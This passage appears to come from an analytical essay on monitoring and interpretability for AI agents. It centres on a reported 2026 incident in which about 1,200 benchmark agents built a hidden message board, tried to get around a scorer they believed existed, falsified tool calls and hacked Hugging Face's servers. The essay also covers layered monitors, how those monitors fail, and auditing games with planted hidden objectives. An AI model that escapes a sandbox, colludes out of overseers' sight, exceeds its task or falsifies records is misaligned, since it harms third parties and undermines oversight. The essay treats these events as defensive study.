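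The probe missed three times as many attacks when they were spread over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. It also reads only the user's input. An agent that begins with a legitimate task and goes wrong ten hours later may never receive the kind of request the probe was trained to detect.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their safeguards as reduced. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents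 had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The sandboxes shared only an internal repository, from which the agents installed software. Agents could create directories in its cache and read the names of directories that other agents had created. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible created a directory whose name was a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages this way. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

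The second premise of the composition argument was therefore false, because a diagram of the intended connections would have shown none between agents. OpenAI had some warning of this, since agents had used the same repository to leave each other messages in June. OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages, and approved new experiments the next day.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to generate flags without breaking into anything, but in their reasoning they assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. Hundreds of agents worked on ways around this check, which OpenAI had not implemented, and some searched the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for information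 about the scorer.

The decision to attack Hugging Face developed over two days. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had started the message board posted about a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might be useful. A second agent found working credentials the next day and, early on 11 July, a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon a third agent ran its own code on them. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90 per cent joined.

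The Hugging Face attack differs from the refunds example, in which every agent was harmless. Many of the agents involved wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Tests of single agents on impossible tasks might well have revealed a readiness to cheat. OpenAI itself reported that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

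The incident is better evidence that connections change what agents can achieve. METR judges that the group reached milestones even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot learn from how the scorer treats that answer. In a group, it can arrange for the others to find out. Several agents gave up their own chance of success to test the scorer this way.

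### What reasoning and messages revealed

The investigators had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. The messages showed that one agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. The agents also developed conventions for pausing and vetoing each other's plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

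The messages were terse and hard to interpret alone, so the investigators relied on the reasoning to infer motives. They looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60 appeared to be motivated mainly by learning about the scorer, and about 30 by finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, though METR cautions that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Ethical objections occasionally had an effect. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from a hacked account, another vetoed the idea as social engineering.

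Matching messages to transcripts also let the investigators check how complete their evidence was. In a random sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. They concluded that their evidence covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI assembled by searching for signs of intrusion, contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

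The record of actions was less trustworthy than it looked, because about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. The agents often stated openly in their reasoning that the recorded result was false. The investigators found no sign that agents had manipulated the reasoning, but they could not rule out subtler falsification of actions. In this incident, the reasoning helped investigators find errors in the log, although one would normally expect to use the log to check the reasoning.

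### Using AI to read the transcripts

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used computing credits worth about $400,000 and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A later search specifically for tampering found 96 transcripts that contained them, but still missed some.

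GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis, but the investigators were not confident they would have noticed.

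Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, described the automated analysis as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt that AI models can reliably monitor other models' reasoning. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because reconstructing several days of activity by 1,200 agents is much harder than flagging a sentence where one agent admits it is exceeding its instructions. The failed search for deception is the more troubling evidence, because it shows that a monitor can miss a whole type of misconduct if its instructions don't describe it precisely.

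### Monitors before and after the breach

OpenAI already had monitors of this kind, and in March 2026 it described how it checks the reasoning of its internal coding agents during real work (summarised in ScatterAI, 2026). It also received warnings before the breach. In late May an internal team noticed that models were reaching the open internet from their sandboxes, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. The evaluation continued, so detection was only part of the problem in this case.

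In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI claims that its production guardrails would have recognised the activity as unsafe. It also estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But they concern a single incident that the company already understood, and a monitor's value also depends on how often it raises false alarms. OpenAI has since begun to examine agents' reasoning, tool use and actions more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Watching actions helps because an agent must act to do damage, whatever it writes beforehand, though the falsified tool calls show that the monitor needs a record that agents cannot change.

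Monitoring an agent's reasoning works only while the reasoning is monitorable, meaning that a reader can tell from it what the agent is doing and why. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had become less monitorable. The July transcripts may therefore be easier to read than those of a future incident.

### What activations might have added

The investigators worked from text and could not run the internal research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. With access to the weights, the investigators could have reproduced the activations almost exactly by running the model over a transcript, even if nobody had saved them at the time. This would have worked even for falsified tool calls, because the agents saw only the outputs that the transcripts recorded.

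Activations might have shown whether the agents that never mentioned that the attack was out of scope still represented that fact. Researchers could train a probe on agents that did mention it, then test the probe on the others. They would have to check that the probe was not just responding to the topic of Hugging Face. Patching could help separate the two main motives. If suppressing an agent's representation of the scorer made it much less likely to join the attack, while suppressing its representation of task solutions did not, then the interest in the scorer that it wrote about would also have affected its decision to join.

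The amount of text makes this difficult. At a million tokens per transcript, 1,300 transcripts contain 1.3 billion positions, and a probe that misfires on one token in 10,000 would produce 130,000 false alarms. Tong and Yu (2026), in *Bypass Observation*, propose a broader instrument, a permanent read-only attachment that translates the vectors at many layers into likely next words. Reading every layer would increase the model's computation by a fraction of roughly

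$$\frac{V}{12d},$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $d$ is the length of the vectors. That comes to 34 per cent for GPT-3, an older and very large model. For Llama-3 8B, which has a larger vocabulary and shorter vectors, a more detailed estimate is 241 per cent. Reading fewer layers would cost less. Tong and Yu have not tested the design, and they warn that a fluent readout can still be misleading.

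Access to the model would also let investigators run experiments that no transcript can replace. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has argued investigators should ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and which training runs reinforced its behaviour. Both questions were outside the scope of the July investigation.

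### From a feature to a group's decision

No single forward pass contained the decision to attack Hugging Face. An attribution graph might explain why the first agent wrote the company's name in its post on 9 July. To explain how the attack grew to 700 attackers, a researcher would also have to trace that post into the context of the agent that found the credentials, through that agent's searches and their results to its announcement, and then into hundreds of other contexts. Few methods attempt to explain even one of these steps starting from activations.

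The investigators built something like a rough attribution graph at the level of messages. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the most important messages that each agent read and wrote, and rated from 1 to 5 how much each message had changed the reader's behaviour. These ratings are observational. A causal test would sample an agent's next action many times with and without one message in its context. If the agent joined the attack in 80 of 100 samples with the message and 30 of 100 without it, the message made that agent more likely to join.

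The message may have mattered much less to the group, because another agent could have posted the same discovery an hour later. That agent would have been the system's version of a backup circuit. The July agents did sometimes duplicate each other's inventions, and at least two of them apparently came up with personal mailboxes independently. To measure a message's effect on the group, researchers would have to rerun all the agents without it many times, since small random differences between agents' actions can grow as other agents respond to them.

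A coarser description is easier to obtain. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent, and a monitor could track that share without reading any activations. But it would not have given much warning. A single agent, less than a tenth of one per cent of the group, found both the credentials and the way to read Hugging Face's files. What it found redirected nearly all the agents, but the agent itself would have almost vanished from any average over the group, like a dangerously irrelevant variable in renormalisation.

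Interpretability has one advantage at this scale because most of the agents were copies of one model. A feature that inclined the model to help its "peers", as many of the agents put it, would have been present in more than a thousand of them. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain their behaviour. If researchers found such a feature, they could suppress it in every copy, rerun the group in a sealed replica of the environment, and compare how many agents joined an attack. This experiment would link a direction in one model's activations to the behaviour of a whole system, but it would require the model's weights, a faithful replica of the environment, and enough runs to distinguish the feature's effect from chance.

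## Ways to arrange tools in layers

The July investigators chose their tools after the attack, with the transcripts in front of them. A developer who hopes to stop the next attack while it is under way has to choose beforehand, and she can't afford to run every tool on every token. Layered transparency is a plan that sets out which tool runs when, what result triggers a deeper look, and who sees the findings. For the shop's agent, the plan could be short:

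- On every run, a script searches the action log for edits to test files.
- If the script finds one, a language model reads the agent's reasoning and closing message and judges whether the message discloses the edit.
- If the message hides it, the run stops and the programmer gets an alert.
- Once a week, a researcher takes a few of the stopped runs and patches features to learn what steered them.

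This plan starts with the tool that takes the fewest resources to run. Other proposals order layers by the strength of the claim each tool supports, by the job each layer does, or by who needs the answer, and these orders can differ. The script takes almost no resources to run, yet it gives a firmer guarantee than the patching experiments because it finds every test-file edit recorded in the log.

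### By cost

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that uses little compute checks every exchange, catching 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. A second monitor, which uses more compute, checks only the flagged exchanges. On unfiltered traffic, it would catch 90 per cent of harmful exchanges and wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. People review the exchanges that both monitors flag.

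| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Cheap monitor flags | 95 | 99,999 |
| Both flag, if their errors are independent | 85.5 | 500 |
| Both flag, if their false alarms overlap fully | 85.5 | 50,000 |

If the two monitors' errors are independent, about 586 cases a day reach the reviewers, and some 15 per cent of them are real. At five minutes a case, six people could read them all. But if the second monitor saw the whole day's traffic, it would wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of it, or 50,000 exchanges. If the first monitor flags those same exchanges, perhaps because both monitors react to the vocabulary of computer security, all 50,000 reach the reviewers. Fewer than two cases in a thousand are then real, and reading them would take more than 500 people. Each monitor's error rates on ordinary traffic are the same in both scenarios, so the developer needs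 to test the second monitor on traffic that the first has already flagged.

Later stages can't catch what the first stage misses, which here is five harmful exchanges a day. If either monitor alone could send a case to the reviewers, and the monitors' errors were independent, they would together miss only one harmful exchange every two days. But the costly monitor would have to read everything, and the reviewers would get about 150,000 false alarms a day.

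OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that the company runs on its internal traffic. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, tuned to miss as little as possible even if that causes more false alarms. At layer 1, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Layer 2 is an investigative agent that can read the whole history and run code in an isolated environment to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive work, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

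The stages also depend on how high the stakes are. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, frontier training runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go directly to the model reviewer. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up context.

Elsewhere, OpenAI sends layer 1 a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes did not flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. In the example above, such a sample would add about 495,000 exchanges a day, increasing the costly monitor's workload to six times its original size. The sample would be a very poor way to catch harm, since it would contain one harmful exchange every four days, but a good way to discover types of misconduct that the probes miss. If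 they missed a type that occurred 1,000 times a day, about 50 cases would appear in the sample daily.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded July attack with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents first left the sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the real agents had breached Hugging Face. Nobody has published an independent check of this test. Better evidence comes from a real escape in September, when a model in training reached the internet through DNS queries, the requests computers use to look up web addresses. The monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the evaluations where the attack began, and no arrangement of layers could have made up for that.

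A monitor can also fail because it covers too short a stretch of activity. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a long-running model, during limited internal use, failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and, among other changes, added a monitor that follows the whole run.

### By strength of guarantee

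None of these monitors can show that a model contains no plan to deceive. In 2022, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger ranked claims of this kind in a "tech tree" of transparency and interpretability, where harder levels depend on easier ones.

Best-case transparency concerns a part that the researcher picks, such as one attention head, and asks what it does. Worst-case transparency asks whether any part of the model has some property. If $P(c)$ means that component $c$ helps to plan deception, a best-case tool settles $P(c)$ for a chosen $c$, while a worst-case tool has to settle whether

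$$\exists c\; P(c).$$

A "no" covers every component, including those nobody thought to examine. Robust-to-training transparency also requires a tool to stay accurate after developers have trained the model on the tool's output. If training penalises a high score on a deception probe, the score may fall because the model stops deceiving, or because it comes to represent deception in a way that the probe can't detect.

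Hubinger also separated models that actively try to evade the tools from those that don't. His eight levels fit into a grid, shown here with the progress made since:

| What the tool must do | For a chosen part | Anywhere in a model that isn't evading it | Anywhere in a model that is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the finished model | 1: partly reached | 4: not reached | Treated with 7 |
| Explain how training produced it | 2: partly reached, mostly in small networks | 5: not reached | 7: not reached |
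| Stay accurate when training uses its output | 3: not reliably reached | 6: not reached | 8: not reached |

The attribution graphs that gave satisfying insight for a quarter of prompts belong to level 1. For level 4, Hubinger recommended auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another searches for it. Researchers have since automated the search. Interpretability tools can help the automated auditor, but it performs best with tools that need no access to the model's internals. Its success also depends heavily on the training method that produced the flaw, so it still falls short of giving a reliable answer about every component.

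Current practice suggests that level 3 is still out of reach. OpenAI's training guidelines, for example, keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide things from monitors that read that reasoning. This precaution would be unnecessary if the monitors were robust. Probes have the same weakness. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that the two probe systems it reviews target misuse by users and don't address models that learn to evade probes during reinforcement learning.

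Hubinger thought level 6 would bring solving alignment within reach. A developer at that level could not remove deception from a model that already deceives, but she might prevent it by training away something that deception requires. With only levels 4 and 5, she couldn't tell whether her model was deceptive, and therefore whether her tools worked on it. Readers of the original post objected that someone might reach level 6 with small image classifiers and learn little about language models, and that a level reached with one architecture might be lost with the next.

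The tree ranks tools by what they can prove but doesn't specify when to run them. It is still a useful check on a plan ordered by cost, because the last and most expensive layer can easily seem the most conclusive. OpenAI's investigative agent reads entire histories, but its findings apply only to the runs it examines.

### By function

Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, sort layers by the job they do and find five:

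- Legibility makes an agent's reasoning and actions observable.
- Specification states what the agent may and may not do, in a form that a machine can check.
- Mediation controls what the agent can affect, for instance by restricting its tools.
- Evaluation assesses whether the system behaves as intended.
- Escalation brings in a person and keeps the system safe in the meantime.

They cross these layers with six concerns (alignment, robustness, adversarial defence, security, governance and accountability) and fill the resulting 30-cell matrix with existing work. Red-teaming, for example, goes in the cell for evaluation and adversarial defence. They argue that specification is the least developed row, although the other four depend on it. For instance, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is of little use until somebody decides what it should flag.

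The shop's refunds fit this diagnosis. The software had logs, a limit and a manager to call on, but nobody had given it a rule for the total refunded on one complaint:

$$\sum_{r \,\in\, \text{complaint}} \text{amount}(r) > £100 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{a manager must approve}.$$

The shop could use this one rule to block the second lamp's refund, write a test case for its evaluators and trigger a call to the manager.

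Kumar and Jha give a harder example, in which a bank's assistant summarises a news item where an attacker has hidden an instruction to recommend a wire transfer. The assistant drafts an email, and a busy manager sends it. In their view, the missing rule is that news may inform a summary but not produce recommendations to act. A program can add up refunds exactly, but it needs a classifier to decide whether a sentence recommends an action, and the classifier will make errors like any other monitor. Someone also has to foresee the problem before writing the rule.

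The matrix is a classification, and Kumar and Jha base their verdict on systems they chose themselves, leaving a structured survey for later. They are also building CARMA, a prototype for agents that move and transform data between databases. They designed it so that one specification drives enforcement, evaluation and escalation, but so far it meets only some of their design principles.

*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) describes a framework with only two layers. Its example is an agent that watches for leaks while liquid hydrogen is loaded as fuel. The first layer flags inputs unlike the agent's training data. An alert doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since the agent may be adapting well to new circumstances. The second layer therefore shows the agent's internal operations to a human operator, who decides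 whether to switch to a fallback.

This proposal has not been implemented, and it assumes that other measures have dealt with adversarial inputs. It would also have missed the shop's agent, because a failing test is one of the most ordinary inputs a coding agent receives. The first layer would have raised no alert, so the operator would have had no reason to look at the second.

### By audience

The operator of a hydrogen terminal, the engineer who retrains the agent and the inspector who licenses the site need different evidence. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight by similar roles. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects one report before it harms a patient. A designer looks for declining accuracy across many reports and retrains the system. A compliance officer can order the retraining. Each needs information at a different level of detail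 and the power to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot prevent it.

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers about what they want from transparency. Among users, 28 per cent said current practice met their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of builders and 49 per cent of policymakers. But the three groups wanted mostly the same things, chiefly accuracy and privacy, and their priorities shifted with the situation, so a fixed layer for each profession may be the wrong design. The evidence is limited because the survey measured whether people believed a feature was available, so some of the users' dissatisfaction may concern features they hadn't noticed.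 Also, none of the 13 features it covered was a reading of a model's activations.

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a January 2026 agenda by Barez, proposes letting users choose how detailed an explanation they get. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis could ask why the model made it, get an answer in medical terms, and request more mechanistic detail. If she found a mistake, an AI agent would locate the features or circuits responsible, edit the model permanently and check for side effects. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps experts catch errors, which is a better standard than whether it satisfies them. He calls the proposal "not a finished system".

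One of Barez's examples shows a danger in the last step. A patient who has just taken a long flight has a cough and is short of breath, and the model suggests a lung infection. The explanation shows that features for air travel and jet lag were inactive. Barez treats jet lag as the more probable diagnosis and would steer the model towards it. But breathlessness after a long flight can also signal a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. It would help the doctor to learn that the model did not use the flight, but permanently editing the model to favour jet lag could harm her next patient. Such edits would also affect the other layers, because a probe trained on the old model's activations may be less accurate on the new one's.

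### Joining the layers in a safety case

A safety case explains why the tools' results, taken together, should be convincing, which a plan for running the tools doesn't do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

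In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring, and notes that they don't cover deployment.

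Those three headings can support a single argument. Suppose its top claim is that a training run is acceptably unlikely to cause harm outside its sandbox.

| Supporting claim | Evidence from the guidelines | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to escape | Training data cleaned of exploitable tasks, penalties for hacking the environment, a limit on how often the model recognises tests | The model behaves well only in tests |
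| An attempt rarely succeeds | Attacks on the sandbox by earlier versions of the same model | A later version is more capable |
| Someone stops an escape before it does harm | Live monitors, automatic pauses, transcripts that nobody can alter | The escape resembles nothing the monitors know |

With $A$ for an attempt, $E$ for an escape and $U$ for a failure to stop it in time, the probability of harm is at most

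$$P(A)\,P(E \mid A)\,P(U \mid A, E).$$

If these factors are 1 in 100, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the bound is 1 in 100,000. But the developer may have measured the last factor on simulated escapes, when it should be the rate for attempts that actually get past the sandbox, which are likely to be unusual. If the monitors miss half of those attempts, the bound rises to 1 in 20,000. Writing out the argument exposes this gap, which readers could easily miss in three separate reports on alignment, containment and monitoring.

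The kind of evidence each layer should supply also depends on the argument. For the third claim, evidence that a monitor is accurate is not enough, because the response also has to be faster than the harm. The 18 minutes from escape to human review in September would be fast enough for an attack that takes 30 hours, but too slow for one that takes ten minutes.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the method carries over to highly capable AI. Safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for. They then specify the conditions in which it will operate, usually considering intended use rather than attacks. In July, the agents turned a software repository into a message board, and a boundary drawn around each sandbox would have left out that channel. Listing all the operating conditions is also hard when the system can seek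 out new ones.

In September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its guidelines. Two months later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and described a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is least certain, and puts more weight on alignment and system controls as the model gains wider access. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the September proposals would be far ahead of existing practice if fully implemented, but might still not be enough.

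### Whether another layer adds information

A sceptic could reply that extra layers mostly make people feel safer. For some layers this is demonstrably right. Suppose $X$ is what the agent did, $Y$ is a monitor's report and $Z$ is a summary that someone writes from the report alone. Information theory then guarantees that

$$I(X; Z) \le I(X; Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. The summary may be easier to read, but it can't contain more evidence about the agent than the report did. OpenAI's layer 3 escapes this objection because it brings in network logs, which the earlier layers did not read.

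A layer that reads new material may still add little if its false alarms overlap with those of an earlier layer. In the earlier example, the odds that an exchange is harmful are about 1 to 1,050 after the cheap monitor flags it. If the two monitors' errors are independent, a second flag is 180 times as likely for a harmful exchange as for a harmless one, and the odds improve to about 1 to 6. If their false alarms overlap fully, the second flag is only 1.8 times as likely, and the odds improve to 1 to 585. A manager who hears that the two monitors agree might be equally confident in either case.

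The developer can measure the difference by planting known harmful cases in the traffic, along with harmless ones that resemble them, and counting how many decisions the new layer corrects and how many it makes worse. OpenAI's random sample serves a similar purpose for its probes. She should also record what people did with each alert, because a correct alarm that leads to no action, like the one at OpenAI in June, does not prevent harm.

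## What agreement between different tools shows

Suppose a probe gives the shop agent's closing message a high score for deception, a sparse autoencoder lists a "workarounds" feature just before the edit, and a natural-language autoencoder describes an attempt to satisfy a grader. None of these reports would convince a careful auditor, but she may think that all three together should. Agreement of this kind is convergent evidence if the tools rest on different assumptions. The argument for relying on it has three premises:

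1. Each tool is informative about the claim.
2. The tools' errors are independent.
3. The tools test the same claim.

If all three hold, agreement is strong evidence for the claim, because unrelated mistakes would rarely coincide. Researchers have begun to check these premises for current interpretability tools, with mixed results.

### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

A tool is informative about a claim if its report is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Measuring this takes many claims already known to be true or false, which are hard to get because nobody knows the causes of most of what a model does. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by judging an explanation by its predictions. For example, if a model made a mistake because of a particular word, changing the word should prevent the mistake, and anyone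 who can run the model can test that.

Their pipeline, CHIVE, starts with ordinary prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots. For the main evaluation, they sampled 30 responses from the model under study to each of 4,714 prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30 per cent of them. It also wrote a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which a second model used to grade every later response. Opus then investigated each behaviour with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, sampling 30 new responses each time to see how the rate changed. Finally, a judge scored how well these experiments supported the explanation.

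In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, described a function that generates random whole numbers. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so with a `max` of 10 and a `min` of 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. After Opus renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused most of the errors.

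Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by no more than 15, and left out those in between. The false claims are not easy to dismiss, because Opus had selected each one as plausible enough to test. After filtering out unclear and unreproducible cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

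A predictor model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it saw only the transcript and the claim. In three other conditions it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. It could not intervene on the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

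| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of tool calls. Claude Fable 5 optimised the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this didn't help either. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on the natural-language autoencoder, so they had no obvious motive to find that these tools don't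 help.

The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but it hardly ever connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the cause for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues in favour of the claim appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones.

By the ordinary definition, then, the descriptions were informative, since a clue was about 1.6 times as likely when the claim was true. But adding the clues to the prediction from the transcript raised the score by only 0.001. An auditor who has read the transcript needs to know how much more likely the clue is given what she already knows,

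$$\frac{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{claim true, transcript})}{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{claim false, transcript})},$$

and on this evidence that ratio was usually close to 1.

The averages also hide some large changes in both directions. In one early run, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as listing famous streamers, a group that includes xQc, and the predictor lowered its probability that the default mattered from 0.56 to 0.32. In another run, the descriptions revealed a memorised association and raised the predictor's probability for a true claim from 0.25 to 0.72.

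### Games with a planted flaw

Activation-reading tools have done better in auditing games, where researchers plant the flaw. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of pleasing the models that score answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered this objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders. In a later game, investigators who could only converse with the models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming.

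AuditBench replaces the human teams with an automated investigator so that researchers can repeat the game. It has 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, interacts with a target and makes ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It generates many varied openings for the target to complete as plain text, and does not read activations.

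Tools that used the model's internals helped in some cases and hurt in others. With the milder training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They left the rate at about 34 per cent on models that had learned from demonstrations of the behaviour. With stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on both kinds of model.

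One of the successes looks like convergent evidence. A model trained on documents was selectively sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two text-based tools. The tools differ in what they read, and in each case the investigator could check their suggestions with ordinary questions.

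But a planted flaw may be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after training on a narrow topic, averaging the differences over the first five tokens of unrelated web pages. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these differences decoded to words such as "culinary". An automated investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only send prompts, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect.

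Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used several methods to train the same habits, such as a preference for Italian dishes, into small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. An investigator using activation oracles identified the habit 41 per cent of the time in models trained directly, but only 16 per cent in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Unlike Minder and colleagues, they found that adding unrelated data did not reliably make a habit harder to detect. How well a tool appears to work in a single game can therefore depend on how the designers planted the flaw.

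Karvonen and colleagues convincingly explain why the same tools help in these games but not in CHIVE. If a model is hiding the word "moon", an investigator can look for an active concept that nothing in the prompt suggests. In CHIVE, the cause is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter's name, which any tool would show even if it had no effect on the answer. The investigator has to learn which of many ordinary concepts affected the answer, and the tools seldom showed this.

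Defenders of these tools often reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which had finished training before the cases appeared, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least six times out of ten. Once someone has noticed a behaviour, then, choosing between plausible causes seems harder than thinking of them, though four cases are too few to settle the matter. The tools may still be useful for scanning thousands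 of transcripts that nobody has read.

### Activation readings in system cards

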